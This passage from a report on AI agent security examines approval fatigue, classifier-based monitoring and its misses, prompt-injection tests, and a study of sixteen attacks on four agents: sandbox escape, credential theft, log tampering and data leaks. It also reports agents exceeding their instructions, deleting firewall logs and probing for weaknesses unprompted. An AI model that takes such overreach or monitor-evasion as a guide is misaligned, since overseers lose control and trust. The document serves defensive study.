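*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes from this kind of fatigue that asking a person about more actions can make an agent less safe. It bases this on a model of a tiring reviewer, not on a study of people. Anthropic's figures allow a rough illustration. Suppose a filter passes only the riskiest requests to a person, including nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. If the person refuses 17% of the dangerous requests they see, about 15% of all dangerous requests are stopped (0.9 × 17%). A person who sees every request stops only about 5% of the dangerous ones after the first 50 requests.

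Even 15% is a poor result, so people need to understand what they are approving as well as see fewer prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the action would do, with some cases involving both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

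Many users also turn permission prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users of Claude Code's command-line version had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

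People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about the software's design rather than its safety, but they suggest that users were reading the plans. A plan also describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language, whereas even a programmer may find a command hard to interpret. A request to approve a deletion could likewise name the database and state the number of records and the date of the latest backup.

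According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Automatic approval is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly, so organisations that rely on it have to check the sandbox's configuration more carefully.

People can supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting it, as well as by approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work instead of judging each step. The agencies also recommend live monitoring and interruption, but these help only when the stop command works and the damage happens slowly enough for someone to use it. Summer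 Yue was watching her agent but could not stop it from her phone.

### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes auto mode, an alternative to approval prompts introduced on 24 March 2026. In August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. A second model, called a classifier, reviews actions that could do real harm and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The agent can then try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

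The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore cannot argue for a bad action, and text planted in a web page does not reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, for example, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or guessed it.

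In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone.

The classifier did less well on real mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions during actual work. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change does not authorise overwriting its history. The same version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff.

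Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used different modes for different kinds of work.

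Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks bypassed, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative, because a similar reviewing model cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%.

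Automatic review also has trouble when an instruction is unclear. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents going beyond deliberately ambiguous requests.

The joint guidance allows for such systems, since it recommends a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy. It still requires a person to approve high-impact actions, and Anthropic likewise tells users to review major changes to production systems themselves. Anthropic's experiment suggests that an approval button shown in the middle of other work is not enough for such a review. Someone who is not using the agent would have a better chance of noticing a mistake if they received a separate request that plainly described the action's effect.

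A system can refuse some actions outright instead of asking the user to approve them. Auto mode never approves sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave the mode or run the command personally, which is much harder to do by reflex.

### OWASP and NIST

The agencies recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. They list its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* as further reading. The list covers types of risk, while the guidance gives more space to what an organisation should do at each stage, from design to daily operation.

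OWASP has separate entries for memory poisoning and for attacks that exploit people's trust in agents. The agencies discuss memory mainly as a route for prompt injection, and they treat the human reviewer mainly as a safeguard. Given the approval figures, OWASP is right to treat the reviewer as a possible weak point too. The agencies also warn that existing frameworks may miss attacks unique to agents, but they name OWASP's older list for language models rather than its newer one for agents, so the gap may be smaller than they suggest.

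On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, with a new index for attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December. The draft is more technical than the joint guidance, which tells organisations what to do now. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* may eventually be more useful to an organisation that must prove compliance. An overlay selects and adapts controls from NIST's general security catalogue for a particular use. NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but by late October it had posted only an outline for predictive AI, which does not cover agents.

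The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, backed by cryptographic keys. In its February concept paper, NIST was still asking what information such an identity should contain and whether it should last beyond a single task. An organisation can follow the guidance now, but may have to change its system when standards appear.

The largest difference is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which two of the same agencies, NSA and CISA, wrote with NIST. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so the document does not treat prompt injection as the primary cause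 of a control incident.

By this definition, the attack on Hugging Face was a control incident at OpenAI, while an EchoLeak attack would not have been one. The distinction helps developers learn about their agents' own behaviour. It is less helpful in the first hours of an incident, when defenders may not know whether anyone instructed the agent. The joint guidance covers both kinds of event, so an organisation can use one plan to contain either before it knows the cause.

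The October document also advises companies to assume, when designing their security, that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The spring guidance recommends limiting damage from unexpected behaviour, but does not go as far as treating every agent as a likely intruder.

### Old faults or new ones

The agencies partly agree with both sides of a dispute over whether agents create new security problems. They describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to secure them within their existing frameworks. They also warn that those frameworks may not cover some attacks unique to agents.

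*AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Several of the incidents support this view, because the faults involved would have been dangerous even without an agent. PocketOS's token granted too much access, Salesloft stored its customers' tokens where an intruder could reach them, and Hugging Face had mistakenly given a shared account administrator rights.

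NIST, NSA and CISA accept that traditional security still matters, but write that control incidents raise "novel considerations", which they trace mainly to agents' ability to act on their own and their skill at hacking. Another argument is that agents take instructions in ordinary language, which exposes them to prompt injection.

The disagreement is partly about what "new" means. One practical test is whether an established security technique, properly applied, would stop the attack. If so, an organisation can fix the problem without waiting for research.

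### Four agents attacked like operating systems

Pirch and colleagues provide evidence for such a test. An operating system's central program, the kernel, checks each request to open a file or use the network and refuses those the user has no right to make, so the system does not depend on its users behaving well. The researchers argue that an agent program should likewise treat its language model as an untrusted user and check its requests.

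The researchers tested four agents that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw is the best known. IronClaw is a similar agent designed for security, Nanobot has a deliberately small core, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. They mostly used the recommended default settings but turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox. All four agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model.

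The 16 attacks came either from someone who could message the agent or from a malicious skill, an add-on that describes how to do a task and may include programs. The researchers restored the computer to a clean state before each test. A monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did, so the results did not depend on what the agent reported. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

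The table shows how many attacks succeeded. The totals vary because some attacks did not apply to every agent.

| Protection under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the agent | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Control over tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
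| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw did not use it by default, and all five attacks on that protection succeeded. Only two of 15 succeeded against the three agents with sandboxes. The sandboxes stopped attackers from replacing the agent's own code and stealing stored credentials. The two successful attacks used small gaps, one of which let an attacker change IronClaw's settings. Only NemoClaw had a network filter that prevented the agent from fetching an arbitrary web address.

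These results favour the view that agents inherit old faults, because sandboxes and network filters are decades old. Attackers could also alter the logs of three of the four agents, although operating systems have long supported logs that programs can add to but not change. The agencies recommend the same protection, and one of their scenarios shows why. An insider asks an agent to install a security update and also to "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it to.

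Two attacks worked on all four agents. One obtained another user's private information, and the other made the agent send an unwanted message to a third person. Pirch and colleagues found no protection against either. These are old problems, and operating systems have long kept users' data apart. An agent program could likewise keep a separate store for each user, and check the recipient of every message against a list.

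Separation inside a single task is harder. When an operating system runs several programs in turn, each has its own memory and passes on only what the next one needs. In all four agents, every tool's results go into the same context window. The researchers think agents could give each tool call its own limited context, but they did not build or test this. Such separation could also make agents less capable, as CaMeL's separation of plans from data did.

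The choice of model mattered more than the researchers suggest when they conclude that it had a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. On OpenClaw, all 16 attacks succeeded with Qwen, but only five did with GPT-5.5. The researchers had not adapted the attacks to GPT-5.5, as a determined attacker would. On IronClaw, seven of the 12 attacks succeeded with Qwen and six with GPT-5.5. A cautious model helped the least protected agent considerably, but it did not replace the missing controls in either agent.

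Pirch and colleagues conclude that some of what agents do remains insecure by design. They compare agents with operating systems, and the comparison is weakest where an agent has to read instructions and data together. A computer can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there, but the researchers say defences against prompt injection do not reliably separate instructions from data in this way. They recommend adding controls outside the model, such as data-flow tracking.

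Skills are also harder to review than ordinary programs. A reviewer can read a program and work out which actions it may take, but a skill is mostly a written description, and the model selects tools when it runs the skill. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context window. A permission system can still limit those actions, for example by preventing a weather skill from reading email.

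The attackers in the study gave the agents harmful instructions, so it did not test whether an agent would look for weaknesses unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did. It also left out coding agents, which usually have tighter controls. The results support fixing the familiar faults first, but they do not show that good isolation would contain an agent skilled at finding ways out.
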